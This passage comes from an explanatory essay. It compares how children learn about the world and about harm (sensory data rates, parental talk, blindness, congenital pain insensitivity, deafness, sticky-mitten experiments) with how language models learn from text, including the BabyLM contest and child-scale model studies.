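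A more serious objection is that raw bytes are not usable information. *The restless brain*, an article on the brain's spontaneous activity, gives much lower figures for vision. It reports that about 10 billion bits a second land on the retina, but only about a million leave it, and only about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where the signal arrives. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) summarises a survey by Zheng and Meister, which found that people turn information into outcomes at only about 10 bits a second in tasks such as typing. This rate includes a typist's choice of key but not variations that leave the typed text unchanged.

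Applying each rate to the same 16,000 hours shows how much depends on where one measures:

| Where the information is counted | Rate | Child's total by age four | Size of LeCun's text collection relative to the child's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2025 estimate | 16 million bits/s | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.8 times |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million bits/s | 7 × 10¹² bytes | 12 times |
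| Reaching the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 bits/s | 7 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 1,250 times |
| Affecting the outcome of a task, Zheng and Meister | 10 bits/s | 7 × 10⁷ bytes | 1.25 million times |

None of these rows measures what a child learns. The lowest rate is for choices that affect a task, but a baby who watches a cup roll off a table may learn something without choosing anything. Text is compressible too, so reducing only the child's figure makes the comparison unfair. According to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a set of notes on his argument, LeCun answers the point that video is repetitive by saying that a system needs this redundancy if it learns by predicting its own input. A learner can work out that objects persist because most of what it sees at one moment is still there the next.

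The calculation shows that children take in a lot of data, even though their word counts are low. It is much less useful for judging what they learn about harm, because it covers only vision and most of those bytes record things like floors, faces and furniture. A burn might add almost nothing to a child's total in bytes and still be what she remembers about the stove. Data from touch and pain is harder to estimate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, assumes 4 million touch receptors at 8 bits a second each, or about 4 megabytes a second in total. That is twice LeCun's figure for the eyes, but a commenter objected that the nerves carry much less than the receptors pick up.

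### Words and what is in view

Lived experience could help a child by presenting a word together with the thing it names, as when somebody says "ball" while the child is looking at a ball. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 325 hours of speech from head-mounted cameras worn at home by 19 children aged 5 to 36 months in English-speaking American families.

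Nobody could label that much video by hand, so the researchers used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP scored how well each utterance fitted what the camera showed at the time. To check the scores, they gave people an utterance and four video frames, or a frame and four utterances, and asked them to find the match. People were right more often on pairs that CLIP had scored highly.

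Only 12.6% of adults' utterances closely matched what the child was seeing. The share was about 16% in some families and closer to 8% in others. Close matches included "There's your green chair". Many poor matches were about something absent, as when a parent promised a child lots of cows on the next trip to Ohio, or were part of a conversation between adults.

The true share could be higher or lower. CLIP sometimes gave a good score when the object was missing, for instance to a question about a fork in a kitchen with no fork in view. The transcription software got roughly a third of the words wrong. The researchers also counted only what was visible during the utterance, so a mother who said "ball" two seconds before the child turned to look would not have counted.

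Still, the finding weakens the idea that childhood is a long series of labelled examples. Tan and colleagues note that standard collections of captioned images match words to pictures much more closely than a child's everyday experience does. A current model that learns from such images may therefore get cleaner pairings of words and objects than a toddler does. A text-only model gets no such pairings, though children get them only about one time in eight.

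Words for harm probably score lower than "ball" on this measure, because utterances with more concrete words tended to match the scene better and "hurt" doesn't name a visible object. But when a child hears "that hurts him" while her brother is screaming, the words do match what is happening. CLIP might miss that match because much of the evidence is in the sound and in what she did a moment earlier.

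### Order, repetition and choice

A child's input also comes in a helpful order. Newborns see poorly, and their muscles tend to move together rather than separately. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes the idea that these limits act as a curriculum, giving the infant a simpler world to learn first. Adults also simplify their speech to children, using shorter sentences and fewer different words. Later the child crawls, then walks, and each new skill brings new things within reach.

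In pretraining, developers generally mix documents from many sources, so a model may be trained on a tax form, a love poem and a crash report in quick succession. Some developers, including Xiaomi, change the mixture as training goes on. But engineers schedule these changes, and the model's progress has little influence on what it is trained on next.

The two kinds of data also differ in repetition. A toddler meets the same few people, rooms and toys every day. She repeatedly hears "gentle!" about the same cat, and can compare how it reacts to being stroked and to being squeezed. Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training data, so a model reads about millions of cats, but most appear in only one document. This gives the model more variety than a child gets, but much less chance to learn how one particular animal responds to different treatment.

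Dupoux and his co-authors stress that children decide what to attend to and when to act, watch or ask. For a model, engineers collect the data, choose the tasks and define what counts as success. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that eight-month-olds in high chairs will throw a pile of toys on the floor one after another and watch them fall. He says a helium balloon fascinates them because it does not fall. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a press article about a theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues, attributes children's speed in learning language to such active exploration. The theory draws together evidence from several fields, but the article reports no experiment that separates exploration from children's other advantages.

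Choice matters because, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, systems that learn only by observation struggle to tell causes from correlations. A toddler can pull a cat's tail to find out how it reacts, but a model in pretraining can only read that cats scratch people who do this.

Language models get more frequent feedback than children. In pretraining, every token brings a correction, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens receives trillions of corrections, while a parent may let most of a child's mistakes pass. But the model learns from each correction only what a writer put next, whereas a toddler who gets scratched learns what happened because of something she did. Reinforcement learning brings models closer to the toddler's situation because the feedback depends on what the model does.

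### How mothers treat hitting and biting

The mothers in Dahl's study gave blunter commands when a child hurt someone, and their behaviour differed in other ways too. Dahl's team made 72 visits and coded 1,861 episodes in which a mother tried to stop her child or criticised what the child had done. When a child hurt someone, the victim was a sibling 43% of the time, a parent 40% and a pet 17%.

| | Hurting others | Endangering herself | Mess or inconvenience |
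| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of episodes | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Child had already done it before the mother stepped in | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother comforted or softened her response when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Child obeyed straight away | 59% | 42% | 46% |

A child who cries because her mother has taken her off the kitchen counter has a fair chance of sympathy, but one who cries after being told off for biting usually gets none. Mothers also hardly ever gave in when a child was hurting others. They gave in more often when the child was putting herself in danger, but there were so few episodes that this difference could be due to chance. Dahl suggests that mothers' firmness about hurting others helps children to see it as a different kind of wrong from spilling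 milk.

Children obeyed more readily when they had hurt someone, which suggests that some of them had already noticed the difference. But obeying may also have been easier in those cases, because a bite is often over by the time the mother speaks and the child only has to avoid biting again, while a child on a couch has to climb down. Dahl found the same pattern when the mother used no physical force, so the children were not simply being pulled away.

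At two episodes of hurting others every three hours, a toddler who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 2,700 a year. Mothers gave a reason in 41% of all episodes, and when the episode involved hurting others, 63% of their reasons mentioned the harm to the victim. If mothers explained themselves about equally often for every kind of rule, as Dahl's data suggest, the toddler hears an explanation that mentions this harm roughly 700 times a year. The real number is probably lower, because an older sibling was present at every visit and the visits included a meal.

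Seven hundred sentences is a tiny amount of text compared with what a language model is trained on, but each one is about something the child has just done or tried to do. A model's training data contains far more explanations of why hurting people is wrong, along with revenge fantasies and slapstick in which hurting people is satisfying or funny. Nothing in pretraining marks the mother's "that hurts him" as more important than a joke about someone getting hurt.

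### What writers omit and filters remove

Almost nobody writes down a toddler's bites and slaps. Such omissions are a form of reporting bias, which can make word counts a very poor guide to how often things happen. A person breathes some 20,000 times a day, and most people never see a murder, but in 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found "murdered" nearly four times as often as "breathed" in about a trillion words of web text.

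Adults' conversation is selective in the same way. Parents rarely tell a child that people breathe, but she can learn it by watching her father's chest rise and fall as he sleeps. A text-only model can infer some unstated facts from other sentences, but it is probably worse at inferring how often things happen, because people write about a murder and leave out thousands of uneventful evenings. A model that assumed events were as common in the world as in text would overestimate how much of the world's harm is deliberate and spectacular.

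Developers then filter what people have written. Most say little about how, but Google published its rules for C4, a collection of web text it released in 2019 and 2020. Google removed duplicated passages, pages with very little text and pages that looked like computer code. It also removed every page containing any word from a public list of obscene words. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a sample of the pages this list had excluded and found that only about a third were sexual. Others dealt with medicine, health or law. The list also excluded 42% of the documents that software had classified as African American English, compared with 6% of those classified as White American English.

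Filters affect whose experience a model learns from as well as which topics its training data covers. The word list used to filter the C4 dataset contained "rape" and "rapist", so it excluded pages that used those words, such as pornography, court reports, advice for victims and victims' own accounts. A model trained only on C4 could learn about rape only from pages that used other words for it. Many developers now use trained classifiers, which can judge a page by more than a single word. But classifiers can also filter out text about any subject, including AI itself, and experimenters have begun to measure how this affects models' behaviour.

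## People who lack a form of experience, and infants who are given one

Developers can filter a subject out of a model's training text and measure what the model then fails to learn. Researchers cannot do the same to a child, but some people grow up without sight, pain or a language they can follow, and researchers can compare what they know with what other people know. If someone learns something without the experience that usually teaches it, that experience was not necessary, and the most likely substitute is often what other people say. In one line of experiments, researchers have instead given infants an experience earlier than they would normally have it.

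### Animals and colours without sight

Few people born blind have touched an elephant, so most must learn what one looks like in some other way. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online to provide reference answers.

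In the main task, participants read the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and sorted them into piles by similarity, separately for shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using an index that rises when people need few words and choose the same ones.

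| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Sighted people could label a colour pile in a word or two, such as "black and white" for the panda, zebra, skunk and killer whale. They described shape piles at length, often naming features that several piles shared, such as four legs. Blind people did worst on colour, though they should have done best on it if they learned how animals look mainly by remembering what sighted people told them.

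Kim and her co-authors think blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Mammals usually have fur, and half the blind participants thought hippos do, 45% thought rhinos do, and 30% thought elephants do. Nearly all sighted participants said these animals have bare skin. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such inferences are sometimes more accurate than looking. Sharks are fish, and 55% of blind participants said sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted participants. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

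This kind of inference lets people learn broad categories but not the finer differences within them. Blind and sighted people both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows. It also explains why blind people had trouble with colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common.

The study is more compatible with learning from descriptions than the table suggests, since people may rarely mention a fact even when it is easy to state. Sighted adults, for example, have little reason to tell each other that elephants are grey. Kim and colleagues consider whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their other features, but they know of no evidence for this. The blind participants also disagreed with sighted people about which animals have similar diets, perhaps because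 sighted people learn about more than appearance by watching animals.

Blind people do much better on questions about how colour works. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, participants heard about invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and judged how likely another one was to be the same colour. Because the objects were invented, nobody could have remembered the answer. The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted people gave identical judgements. The two groups also agree that two strawberries are more likely to match in colour than two cars.

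In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 manufactured things were likely to have. Both groups gave more colours to a fairy-tale book than to an instruction manual. In explaining their answers, sighted people often mentioned books they owned, while one blind participant said that children's books need colours to catch a child's attention. The blind participants' estimates correlated strongly (0.82) with other people's ratings of how useful colour would be to each object.

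The researchers asked a version of GPT-4 trained only on text the same questions. Its estimates correlated with those of blind and sighted individuals at about 0.5. Blind people's estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59, and other sighted people's at 0.72. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are, although GPT-4 agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

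People can learn even seemingly visual associations through talk. Many sighted people think of red as heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found the same association in people who had been blind from early in life. The association was weaker in the blind participants, so seeing colours probably strengthens it.

### People who have never felt pain

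A mistake about what hurts can do damage, unlike a mistake about a hippo's skin. People with congenital insensitivity to pain are the closest human case to a concept of harm learned without feeling pain. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but they can't feel that a hot drink is burning their tongue. They are injured more often than other people, so they know a good deal about wounds and broken bones and lack only the experience of pain.

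A genetics paper, *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations*, describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething at six months and showed no distress at the injuries. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, she did not react as a child in pain would, so doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray. By the age of five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her, whereas most toddlers learn not to bite themselves from their own pain.

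Warnings do not always protect people who cannot feel pain. In Scientific American's *MIND on Pain*, the geneticist Geoffrey Woods recalls a boy in Pakistan who entertained people by sticking knives into his arms and leaping out of trees. He died after jumping off a roof. People had presumably told him that these stunts were dangerous. He may not have believed them, or he may have believed them but lacked the fear that pain gives other children.

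Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether people with this condition recognise pain in others. Their 12 patients had never felt pain anywhere in the body. Pinpricks, hard pressure and temperatures of 0 and 50 °C caused them no discomfort. The researchers used three kinds of material to compare the patients with a larger group of people who feel pain normally.

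Participants read about situations such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the control group's. The patients were also about as likely as the control group to see pain in people's faces.

The third kind of material was video of accidents. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post about the study, lists some of the clips, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips came from a website of funny videos and contained no cries or faces in pain. On the same ten-point scale, the patients gave these accidents significantly lower ratings than the controls did, and their ratings varied more among patients. The patients also found the clips less upsetting.

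The tooth example contains more cues to pain than the gymnast example. People often complain about dentists, and the mention of a painkiller is a cue to pain, as is a pained face. The gymnast's fall has no such cue, so the viewer has to look at how a body hits the ground and work out what that would feel like. The patients had learned which events hurt and how much, but some of them underestimated pain when nothing in the scene indicated it.

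The patients may have judged the clips less well partly because their own experience misled them, not only because they lacked information. Someone who has often fallen over without feeling pain has reason to think falls don't hurt. A text-only model has no such memories, so it might judge falls better than the patients by using what people have written about falls. Not every patient gave low ratings. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also gave higher ratings of pain, both for the faces and for the accidents. The controls showed no such relation. Danziger and colleagues conclude that a person can recognise and feel for others' pain without ever having felt pain, but may need more empathy than usual to do so when emotional cues are missing.

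A 2009 brain-imaging study supports the idea that these patients reach the answer by another route. Jarrett (2009) explains in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that many researchers thought people understand another's pain by simulating it with the brain regions that handle their own. Danziger and two colleagues scanned 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched injuries and pained faces. Two regions associated with pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, responded in both groups, even though the patients had never felt pain and so could not have been replaying it.

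The researchers suggest that these regions respond to how distressing a scene is. The same regions are active when people grieve or feel left out, so the patients may have drawn on emotional pain to understand physical pain. Two further results fit this explanation. Higher activity in these regions was associated with greater bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Empathy scores rose with activity in regions that people use to take another person's point of view, but only in the patients.

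Patients who have never felt pain may have brains that developed differently, so other researchers have tried briefly numbing healthy people. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, used hypnosis to numb volunteers' right hands. The volunteers then tolerated heat 1.3 degrees higher before it hurt, and pictures of other people's hands in pain produced weaker responses in the insula and in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports no such effect in a later experiment with 45 people. A fake painkilling gel on the right hand reduced pain in that hand but did not change how people rated pictures of injured right hands or how their brains responded to them. It is therefore still uncertain how much people ordinarily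 rely on their own sense of pain when they see somebody else get hurt.

### Deaf children and false beliefs

People who are blind or cannot feel pain can still follow what others say. Many deaf children, by contrast, see and act normally but may go for years without a language they can fully follow, because their parents can hear and do not know a sign language. Psychologists have studied how this affects the children's theory of mind, usually with a false-belief task.

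In the best-known version, Sally puts an object in one place and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where she will look. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will point to the original place. Researchers also ask where the object is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. Most hearing children begin to pass at four or five.

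Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review decades of this research. In an early Australian study, Peterson and Siegal gave two such stories to 26 deaf children with an average age of ten and a half. Only 35% passed both. The two children in the study who had deaf, signing parents did well, which prompted a larger comparison with three false-belief tasks:

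| Group | Number of children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaf, learned to sign late, hearing families | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Deaf, signed at home from early on | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Partly deaf, grew up with speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The children who signed at home from an early age were as deaf as the late signers, so deafness itself can't explain the delay. Teachers also rated the three deaf groups' current language skills about equally. The obvious remaining difference is that children in signing families can take part from the start in conversations about what people think, want and remember.

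In Nicaragua, Morgan and Kegl used a test that relied less on words. They showed 22 deaf people pictures of events, such as a boy who hooks an old boot while fishing and believes he has caught a fish. Participants then pointed to a picture of what the boy was thinking about. Ten of the 11 who had learned Nicaraguan Sign Language before the age of ten passed, compared with four of the 11 who had learned it after twelve. The late learners still understood a good deal about minds. When they retold a silent cartoon, they mentioned various mental states, though they often left out deception and what a character did not know. Missing early language seems to have affected their understanding of mistaken beliefs much more than their understanding of minds in general.

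Understanding beliefs may depend on language because nobody can see them. A child can tell what someone wants by watching her reach for a cup, but a person with a false belief often looks just like a person with a true one. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, by de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), proposes that sentences reporting another person's claim are especially useful. For example, "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. Three-year-olds have trouble with such sentences. If they hear that a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse, they answer "a mouse" when asked what she said she found.

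Verbs like "say" may prepare children for verbs like "think", since a child can hear what somebody says and check whether it is true. De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. By the last round of tests, understanding sentences with such verbs was the most direct predictor of how well children understood false beliefs, though vocabulary and the ability to hold back a tempting answer had helped earlier. Practice on sentences about what people said also improved false-belief reasoning in a training study with Mandarin-speaking children. But Cantonese has very little of this grammar on the surface, and studies suggest that Cantonese-speaking children can understand false beliefs without mastering such sentences first.

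In Estonia, deaf children who had signed from birth and attended schools that used sign language scored 82% on a set of theory-of-mind tasks, the same as hearing children. Those whose schools insisted on speech scored only 56%, even though they had also signed from birth. The second group had only 13 children, but the result suggests that signing from birth is not enough if conversations later become harder to follow.

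Studies of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, have had conflicting results. In one, children who had received implants between the ages of two and five were still far behind at about eight, with 8% passing every task, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers. In another, children who had received implants at about the age of one did nearly as well as hearing children on Sally-Anne-type tasks (60% against 68%), but the study did not check whether the children had followed the story. Deaf American college students did worse than hearing ones on harder tasks, such as explaining sarcasm, and the age at which they had learned to sign made no difference. As Meristo and Surian point out, the test probably relied on written English, which may have put the deaf students at a disadvantage.

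A test that uses words may measure language more than understanding of minds, so Meristo and colleagues tracked toddlers' eyes during a cartoon without words. A cat sees a mouse hide at one end of a forked tunnel, then leaves. The mouse moves to the other end, and the cat returns and enters the tunnel. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat had last seen the mouse, but none of the ten toddlers with hearing loss did. However, other laboratories have repeatedly failed to reproduce findings from this type of task, even with hearing infants. The delay on tasks that require children to answer is much better established than the claim that deaf toddlers lack an earlier, wordless understanding of belief.

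This evidence has different implications for language models than the evidence on pain. Text contains a huge number of sentences about what people said, thought and got wrong, and models are trained on them from the start of pretraining. But deaf children in hearing families miss both these sentences and conversations in which someone answers what they just said, notices that they have misunderstood and explains. The studies don't separate the effect of the language from the effect of these exchanges, and pretraining supplies only the language.

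### Infants with Velcro mittens

Children understand something about other people's goals long before they can discuss them, so that understanding cannot start with talk. Infants may learn what reaching is for by reaching. Sommerville and colleagues tested this with three-month-olds, who can wave an arm at a toy but not yet grasp it. The infants wore Velcro-covered mittens and played for 200 seconds with a bear and a ball that stuck to the mittens on contact, so they could pick the toys up.

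The infants then watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters swapped the toys' positions. The person now sometimes reached in a new direction for the same toy and sometimes in the old direction for the other toy. Infants who see a reach as just a movement should be more interested in the new direction, while those who see it as aimed at something should be more interested in the new toy. The infants who had already played with the mittens looked longer when the person reached for the new toy. Those who would get the mittens only after the test showed no such preference.

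van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first experiment with these mittens. They found ample support for the claim that the training changes how infants see other people's actions. Two studies by Gerson and Woodward obtained the same result with separate groups of infants, and found that infants who had only watched somebody else use the mittens did not show the effect. What the trained infants had learned was narrow, however. In one of these studies, the effect disappeared when the person in the test reached for toys that the infants had not played with.

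The evidence that the training makes infants better at reaching is weak. In one study, infants who had used the mittens for two weeks went from reaching and grasping 12% of the time to 30%, while infants who had only watched went from 5% to 12%. But the first group had been reaching more than twice as often before the training. Some other studies found no improvement, and in one, infants with ordinary mittens improved more than infants with sticky ones. These results make it harder to accept the usual explanation, that infants understand other people's reaches better because they have become better at grasping. Perhaps the mittens just draw an infant's attention to the link between a hand and a toy. Van den Berg and Gredebäck conclude that nobody yet knows how the training works.

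Acting on objects appears to help infants develop one part of their understanding of goals earlier, but they also recognise some goals without training or relevant experience. Three-month-olds trained with mittens noticed when a person took a needlessly roundabout path to an object, while in early experiments untrained infants seemed not to. Later experiments showed that untrained infants can notice it too, although the effect was larger after training. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes experiments in which infants attributed goals to objects that were not human, and to arms that moved in ways no real arm could. Infants could not have learned about these movements by making them. They also seem to use other signs of a goal, such as whether something moves by itself and whether it keeps heading for the same object.

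### What talk can replace

How well talk replaces an experience seems to depend on what the learner has to work out. Talk is a good substitute when the answer follows from something people discuss, such as what kind of animal a hippo is or what a children's book is for, but a poor one for details that don't follow from anything else, such as the hippo's bare skin, unless somebody happens to mention them. Talk may teach more about false beliefs than watching does. Infants learn a good deal about goals before they understand talk.

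The concept of harm draws on all of these. People can learn from words that a burn is worse than a bruise, or that fraud can ruin someone who has no visible injury. Deciding whether somebody did harm on purpose requires understanding goals and beliefs. The patients who had never felt pain knew what can be learned about harm from words about as well as anyone. They had difficulty noticing an injury that nobody had described, though some managed it. If a text-trained model is like them, it will be weakest at spotting harm in an account of events that doesn't mention it.

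That comparison is seriously limited because all these people have bodies, feelings and several working senses, which they use to make sense of what they hear. A blind person who learns that an animal is round has held round things. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people mimed objects that can be handled as often as sighted people did, but mimed animals less often. People who can't feel pain know grief and fear, and can see a wound. Deaf children taking a false-belief test can watch Sally leave the room. In each case, talk makes up for one missing form of experience in a learner who has many others. Unlike any group of people, a text-only model has to make sense of words using only other words.

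The model has some advantage in this comparison, since it has read far more than any blind person has heard, and GPT-4's estimates of how colourful things are show that a learner can acquire some knowledge without any senses. But the success of people who lack one sense can't show that a learner with none would do as well. The girl who learned not to bite her fingers had never felt pain, but she had seen her own blood and been upset by it, so the adults who reasoned with her could refer to something she had experienced.

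## Models trained on a child's share of data

Researchers can train a model on words alone and choose exactly which words it gets, which nobody can do with a child. If they keep the model and the training procedure the same and change only the data, any consistent difference in what the models learn comes from the data. Researchers call this method controlled rearing, after experiments that raise animals in controlled surroundings. The models are small versions of the ones behind commercial assistants, and many use the design of GPT-2, from 2019.

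### The BabyLM challenge

In BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers compete to build the model that learns most from a fixed amount of text, either 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), about 29% of the standard 100-million-word collection is transcribed talk with children. The rest is mostly children's books, film subtitles, simple encyclopaedia articles and conversations between adults.

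Entrants may use other text, and the winners often use little of what a child hears. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) calculate that child-directed speech made up about 10% of the training text for a 2024 winner and that a 2025 winner used none. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe their entry, which led a new 2026 contest for English, Dutch and Chinese. They trained it partly on text that a large language model had summarised and translated.

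The 2025 contest received 32 models. Changes to a model's design or training objective brought the largest gains. Many entrants tried ordering the text from easy to hard, a little like a child's input, but this was not among the most effective approaches. On grammar, some entries did about as well as a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), hundreds of times more than they had. On EWoK, a test of everyday world knowledge where guessing gives 50%, they scored only about 50 to 54%.

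The BabyLM organisers also ran separate contests for models that learned from pictures or from a teacher model's feedback. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced that they were dropping both because there had been too few entries, no picture-trained entry had beaten the organisers' baselines, and no feedback-trained entry had beaten the text-only entries. These results are weak evidence against the value of lived experience, because the pictures were captioned images rather than a child's view of her home, and only one team entered the picture contest in 2025.

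### Transcripts from twenty families

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, applied controlled rearing to data from real homes. They used transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras that young children wear on their heads. They took the transcripts of 20 families who speak only English, which total 2.8 million tokens and range from about 1,000 to 725,000 per family. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures of families, and one on all the transcripts. They repeated each experiment with two model designs, two sizes of each design and five random starting points.

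Four tests followed. For grammar, the model had to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. For word similarity, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of words with people's ratings. The property-inheritance test used invented words, and a model passed an item if it expected, say, a "wug" to bark after reading that a wug is a kind of dog. EWoK tested whether the model preferred a plausible continuation to an implausible one, in social, physical and spatial situations among others. These are the results for the larger GPT-2 model:

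| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity (correlation) | Property inheritance | World knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The family with most data | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the three tests with percentages. Grammar scores improved with more data, word similarity scores improved a little, and the other two hardly changed. The other three models showed the same pattern. Feng and his co-authors do not break the EWoK score down by subject, but an average this close to 50% makes a good grasp of social situations unlikely. Unfamiliar words can't fully explain the failure, because the researchers removed every test item containing a word that never appeared in the 20 families' transcripts,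 though a single appearance was enough for a word to be allowed.

The result has at least four possible explanations. One is that talk at home teaches children grammar but not how the world works. Feng and colleagues suggest that these conversations may be too narrow, and that books and outings may supply the rest.

One possible explanation is that 2.8 million tokens is very little data. By Frank's estimate, a child in a talkative home hears that much in under three months. The same models improved steadily on all four tests when the researchers trained them on 10 to 200 million words of TinyDialogues, a set of GPT-4-written conversations between children and adults. Scores also rose faster with TinyDialogues than with the real transcripts in most comparisons, so content may matter as well as quantity. However, the smallest TinyDialogues collection was several times larger than all the real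 transcripts combined, so nobody knows whether real talk would have started to help at that size. GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any parent has read, and some of that information presumably went into the dialogues.

The flat score may also be due to the models. BabyLM entries did barely better than guessing on EWoK after training on up to 100 million words, including encyclopaedia articles. If that much informative text has so little effect, a flat score after 2.8 million tokens is weak evidence of what the talk in those 20 homes contained.

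Finally, a transcript contains much less than the child experienced. In one BabyView transcript, a mother says "Put it in the oven for baby and me", then "Oh, hold on", then "Whoopsie". The child could see what was going into the oven and what went wrong, but a model trained on the transcript gets only the words.

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, later studied what such models do learn from a particular home. They trained 144 models on samples of 100,000 words, each from one of 16 children. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from the other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from the 6% of tested words that were missing from a model's training sample, such as names and terms that only one household uses. Counting short sequences of words produced much the same pattern of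 similarity between homes. At this scale, then, models trained on different homes differ mostly in vocabulary.

### Adding what the child saw

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on images as well as words, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn and transcripts of what people said to the child. One part of the model turned video frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for utterances. Training made the two lists more alike when a frame and an utterance had occurred together, and less alike when they had not. When given a word and four pictures, the model usually chose the right picture for 22 kinds of things from the child's video. It did modestly well on 64 kinds of objects in pictures from elsewhere.

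Results from one child's recordings might not hold for other children, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, used more than 500 hours of video from all three children in the same collection, SAYCam. They transcribed the speech with software and trained separate models for each child. The models for all three children learned to match words with pictures, though not equally well. Changing the language part of the model made only a modest difference.

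*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far. It used 2,441 hours of BabyView video from 48 children and kept the word-learning method fixed while varying how the model's vision system was trained. With a vision system trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the model picked the right picture out of four in 81.6% of trials with 60 common objects. With vision systems trained only on the children's video, it scored above chance but far below 81.6%. Both kinds of vision system could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they differed when the model had to learn words from cluttered scenes at home.

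The model's best score therefore depended on far more pictures than a child's share. It also depended on the 10% of utterances that software judged to refer to something visible in the matching frame. Training on those utterances alone raised the score to 88.8%, and removing them reduced it sharply.

The best model also learned, to some extent, which nouns are related. Names for similar kinds of things, such as animals or foods, tended to cluster together, and the model's relatedness scores for pairs of nouns had a correlation of 0.31 with adults' ratings. A simple program that saw no pictures and only tracked which words occur near each other in the same speech reached 0.45. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim that language contains many clues to how concepts relate. The comparison may favour the program, since people could rate "cup" and "coffee" as related because the two words so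 often occur together. The pictures did add something, because the model's scores still matched people's ratings to some degree after the researchers accounted for the word patterns.

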